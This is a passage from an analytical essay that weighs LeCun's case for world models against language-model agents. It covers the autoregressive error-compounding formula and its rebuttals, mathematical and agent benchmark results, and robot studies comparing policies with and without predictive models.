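The numbers on language support LeCun better. By the age of five a child has heard at most about 60 million words, while a language model is trained on more than 100,000 times as many. Children clearly don't get their common sense from huge amounts of text, but a machine could still get something equivalent by a different and much less efficient route.

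Many of the systems that people call language models now learn from images as well as text, and LeCun has widened his criticism to include them. He objects that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text loses most of what matters about the physical world. This objection is about how a system should learn from sensory data, so the number of bytes a child has seen isn't evidence for or against it.

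### One wrong token in a hundred

LeCun also argues that language models have a flaw in how they produce answers. They are *autoregressive*, which means that they generate one token at a time and take their own earlier tokens as input. In a series of posts, which the notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he lets $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

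$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate $e$ of 1% per token, the probability that an answer is correct is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.7% at 500. Halving $e$ only roughly doubles the length at which the probability drops to a given level. LeCun accepted that training could reduce $e$, but not that it could remove the problem, and concluded that language models would have to stop being autoregressive.

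The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the idea that every token carries the same independent risk. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford website, accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes the systems people run, which often check their output.

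A small change to the model shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose that a chain of reasoning goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, as before, but that once it is wrong the model notices and repairs it with probability $c$ at each later step. If $p_t$ is the chance of being on the right track at step $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = (1-e)\,p_t + c\,(1-p_t)$$

and over a long answer $p_t$ settles at $c/(c+e)$. With $e = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, the model is on the right track 91% of the time after 500 steps, where LeCun's formula gives 0.7%.

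Even without repairs, a reliable way to check finished answers would help a lot. A system that succeeds on only 0.7% of its attempts has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. In mathematics, a proof checker can then pick out a correct proof.

An early critical post, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, argues that the problem comes from the training text rather than from generating one token at a time, because the text has few examples of a model's mistakes followed by corrections. A comment on the post says that letting a model reason step by step before answering was already enough to refute LeCun. Developers have since gone much further in that direction with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own output, including its mistakes.

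The formula also gives the error rate needed to finish a task of a given length. A model that cannot recover from errors has an even chance of getting through 100,000 tokens if it averages one fatal error in about 144,000 tokens. An agent that regularly finishes work of that length must either make very few such errors or correct them.

Errors also build up in the rollouts of LeCun's own planner. He handles this by having the planner act, observe and plan again. A language-model agent does much the same when it runs its program and reads the error message. The premise about accumulating errors is the weakest of LeCun's premises, and it gives no reason to prefer either kind of system.

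### What language models have done since

Version C would gain support if agents without a purpose-built world model kept failing at tasks as they grew. In mathematics the opposite has happened. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). Also in October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain computing problems are, using a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced.

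LeCun's 2022 statement that such models are "only capable of very limited forms of reasoning" is therefore out of date. His remark about goals is also out of date, since users now set an agent's goal by typing it.

According to The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind argued in a debate with LeCun that language models had solved Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun replied, when the achievements were still smaller, that they have superhuman knowledge in text form but no basic understanding of physical reality. Mathematics does suit language models unusually well, because people have written down its rules and a checker can easily test every step, so the agent never has to guess what a move will do. But with this reply LeCun defends only the narrower claim that machines need a built-in world model to deal with the physical world, which is close to how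 his co-founder Pascale Fung puts it.

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test and found that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

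That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, and nothing the developers have published suggests that it came from the kind of separate component LeCun describes. The rise counts against a strict version C for work done on a computer. It isn't evidence against version B, because these agents may have formed an implicit model of how software and clients behave. The best agent still fails at more than half of the projects, and nobody has entered an agent built to LeCun's design.

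Gary Marcus reaches a conclusion like LeCun's from everyday mistakes, such as illegal chess moves and invented book titles. The chess example has held up least well. A model that loses track of the board could hardly finish unfamiliar games in about as few actions as a good player, as GPT-6 Astra has done. Models can also prove theorems, and a proof checker rejects a proof of any length if a single step is illegal. The general claim that these systems can't follow rules reliably through a long task no longer holds. This evidence doesn't answer the example of invented book titles, because a model that proves theorems can still make up a reference.

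Marcus's claim about what is *inside* the networks is harder to test, and newer systems may support it. OpenAI's models did much better at ARC-AGI-3 when the software around them preserved their earlier reasoning, and the Schema system did better with a written program of the game's rules. Marcus could say that these additions provide the explicit, updatable model that the network lacks. But they are a record and a program that the language model writes for itself, rather than a predictor trained on video. Someone can therefore agree with Marcus that the networks lack such a model and still reject LeCun's proposal for building one.

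### Robots with and without a predictive model

Robots are the fairest test of LeCun's case, and by late 2026 researchers had two families of models to compare. A *vision-language-action model* starts from a network trained on images and text and learns to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Its robot training doesn't include predicting what it will see next, whereas the training of a *world-action model* does.

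Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, published the most careful comparison in October. They took a policy without prediction and added prediction to it in four ways, keeping the rest of the network and the training procedure the same:

- In the lightest design, predicting the future is only an extra training exercise for the network's visual part.
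- In the second, extra tokens in the main network learn to summarise the future, and the part that chooses movements can read them.
- In the third, a separate stream of computation predicts the future alongside the main network.
- In the fourth, a standalone predictor passes its finished prediction to the part that chooses movements.

They then repeated the test with π0.5, a policy already trained on a large amount of robot data. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks. "Altered scenes" means the robot trained in tidy scenes and was tested in randomly changed ones.

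| Design | New policy, familiar scenes | New policy, moving objects | π0.5, familiar scenes | π0.5, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 52.3% | 10.6% | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| Training exercise only | 62.3% | 11.9% | 63.6% | 41.0% |
| Extra tokens | 64.7% | 13.5% | 68.7% | 46.2% |
| Separate stream | 62.6% | 15.5% | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Standalone predictor | 60.7% | 15.1% | 71.7% | 48.5% |

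Every design helped the new policy in familiar scenes and with moving objects. In familiar scenes, the gain was 5.5 to 8.6 percentage points on short tasks and 16.5 to 26.3 on long ones, which makes sense if prediction matters more when the policy has to look further ahead. On four tasks with real robots, the average rose from 45.0% to between 56.3% and 73.8%, and the separate stream did best. These results strongly support version A, and the advantage of the separate designs with moving objects also gives version C some support.

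With π0.5, the two separate designs added only two or three points, and the lightest design lowered the score by more than five. Ma and colleagues suggest that training the shared part of the network to predict may disturb what it had already learned. A policy with enough robot experience also seems to gain less from learning to predict, as one would expect if some of the same knowledge had already formed in it without that training. The experiment can't confirm this, because π0.5 differs from the new policy in more than its experience.

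Comparisons between finished systems are less controlled, and their results are mixed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, built a world-action model and compared it and others with the leading direct policies on eight sets of simulated tasks. They conclude that neither family is better overall. World-action models tended to do better in conditions like those in their training, while direct policies tended to do better in unfamiliar ones. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting and camera position, the best direct policy scored 89.0%, the best world-action model 83.4%, and their own model 69.2%.

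That is the opposite of what one would expect from LeCun's argument, since a world model is supposed to help most in situations the agent hasn't met. Wang and colleagues think errors build up in long video predictions once conditions change. They also found that predicting detailed images made a robot sensitive to the camera's position. Their model succeeded in 33.8% of the tests with a moved camera, while a world-action model that used V-JEPA 2.1's more abstract representations succeeded in 82.0%. This fits LeCun's preference for abstract prediction, although the second model had also trained on far more data from single-armed robots. In controlled tests by Ma and colleagues, the same V-JEPA representations gave the largest gain in altered conditions with one design but made the policy worse with another.

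Other results cut both ways:

- On a real single-armed robot, Wang and colleagues measured 82.5% success over 120 attempts for their model, 77.5% for another world-action model and 55.0% for π0.5. However, π0.5 dates from 2025 and isn't the strongest direct policy.
- *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) presents a direct policy that came sixth on the benchmark RoboDojo in August, ahead of every system labelled a world-action model. Its success rate was only 7.6%, which shows how hard the benchmark is.
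- *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a world-action model with more than twice the average task progress of leading direct policies on *unseen* tasks and environments, after about 500 hours of varied robot data.
- *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that world-action models often move more effectively toward the right object and disturb other objects less. That evidence is a correlation between existing systems, so the prediction may not be the cause.

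All of these systems are specialists by human standards. On RoboDojo's real robots, the model by Wang and colleagues ranked first with a success rate of 24.4%. These contests still include few robots that compare the consequences of different actions, as LeCun's Mode 2 does, because world-action models mostly predict a single future. The robot evidence therefore favours learning to predict, but provides much less evidence about planning with the predictions.

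### What else an agent needs

In LeCun's own design, the world model is only one of the agent's six modules. This is a good argument against Version E, the claim that a perfect world model would be enough, or nearly enough, for general intelligence.

A world model predicts what will happen, but it doesn't determine which outcome is better. In LeCun's design, the cost module does that. He writes that the design of the intrinsic cost "determines the nature of the agent's behavior", and he wants designers to fix it permanently so that the agent can't drift toward bad behaviour. Somebody still has to decide what the intrinsic cost should contain. One line is enough for the corridor robot, but nobody has written the equivalent for a household.

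An agent also has to explore, because the quality of a learned model depends on the situations it was learned from. The 2022 paper suggests making curiosity part of the intrinsic cost, so that the agent seeks out places where its predictions are uncertain. It leaves open how much a system can learn by watching, how much it must learn by moving its own sensors, and how much it can learn only by acting on things. The answer matters for version D, because internet video might supply nearly all the data if watching is enough, but robots will have to collect the data themselves if acting is essential.

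The agent also needs memory. A transition model can predict what will happen when the agent opens the drawer, but the agent has to remember that it put the keys there. LeCun describes the details of the short-term memory module in his design as "somewhat fuzzy".

Planning could be the hardest part to add. LeCun hopes to improve a sequence of actions gradually by calculating how a small change to each one would alter the total cost. He admits this may fail when the choices are discrete, such as left or right, or when a small change has abrupt effects. The agent would then have to search through the possibilities. He also calls hierarchical planning a "largely unsolved" problem and the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal, because the paper doesn't specify how the configurator would break a complex task into subgoals.

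Experiments already show that these parts matter. The AutumnBench agent with the true rules and the version of Schema without search both had accurate models but used them poorly.

Memory alone can make a very large difference to a system whose knowledge of the world stays the same, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. This weakens one possible defense of version E, that the other modules will be easy to build once the world model exists. The defense has some support, since LeCun calls the world model the most complex piece of his architecture.
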